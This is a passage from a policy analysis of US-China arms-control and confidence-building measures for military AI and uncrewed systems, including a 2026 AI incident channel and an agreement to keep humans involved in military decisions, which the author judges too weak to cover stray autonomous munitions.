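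CNAS recommends that the United States and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines first declare that they will apply existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air to uncrewed systems. The United States would then negotiate small changes to its agreements with China, and only later a fuller set of rules. Either side could suspend the measures. Shugart expects a joint declaration to put pressure on China, but admits that it might also make China more suspicious.

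### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Official contact between the US and China on AI is recent and limited. The two governments held a dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Bucknall and colleagues say this also keeps AI out of nuclear command systems, but the quoted words cover only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system that warned a president of an incoming attack would not obviously violate them, even if the warning was false.

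At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who expected the talks to reveal Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States.

In September, American officials proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, places the proposal at a New York meeting between the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng. After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)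 quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Both promised another exchange in or by November.

Lonergan regards these as confidence-building measures because they have no means of enforcement or verification and don't restrict what either country builds. On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a way to warn quickly of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that the governments also plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. Those exchanges would go beyond RAND's non-technical subjects to cover evaluations, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues rate as harder.

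Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

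Taken literally, the understanding would barely affect the weapons discussed here. If an officer launches six munitions at a headland, a human is involved, even if nobody can contact the munitions afterwards. Nor would it cover a munition that hits the wrong ship because its navigation failed, since nobody launched a major operation.

The incident channel could do more by carrying a warning about a runaway munition or an explanation after a mistaken attack. But the September announcements don't define an incident, and the American plans described in November concern advanced AI models, so a patrol boat that drifts across a border because of a bad satellite signal may not count. China might also stop answering in a crisis, just when a stray weapon made the channel necessary. CNAS observed in 2024 that China tends to treat military communication links as a reward for good American behaviour.
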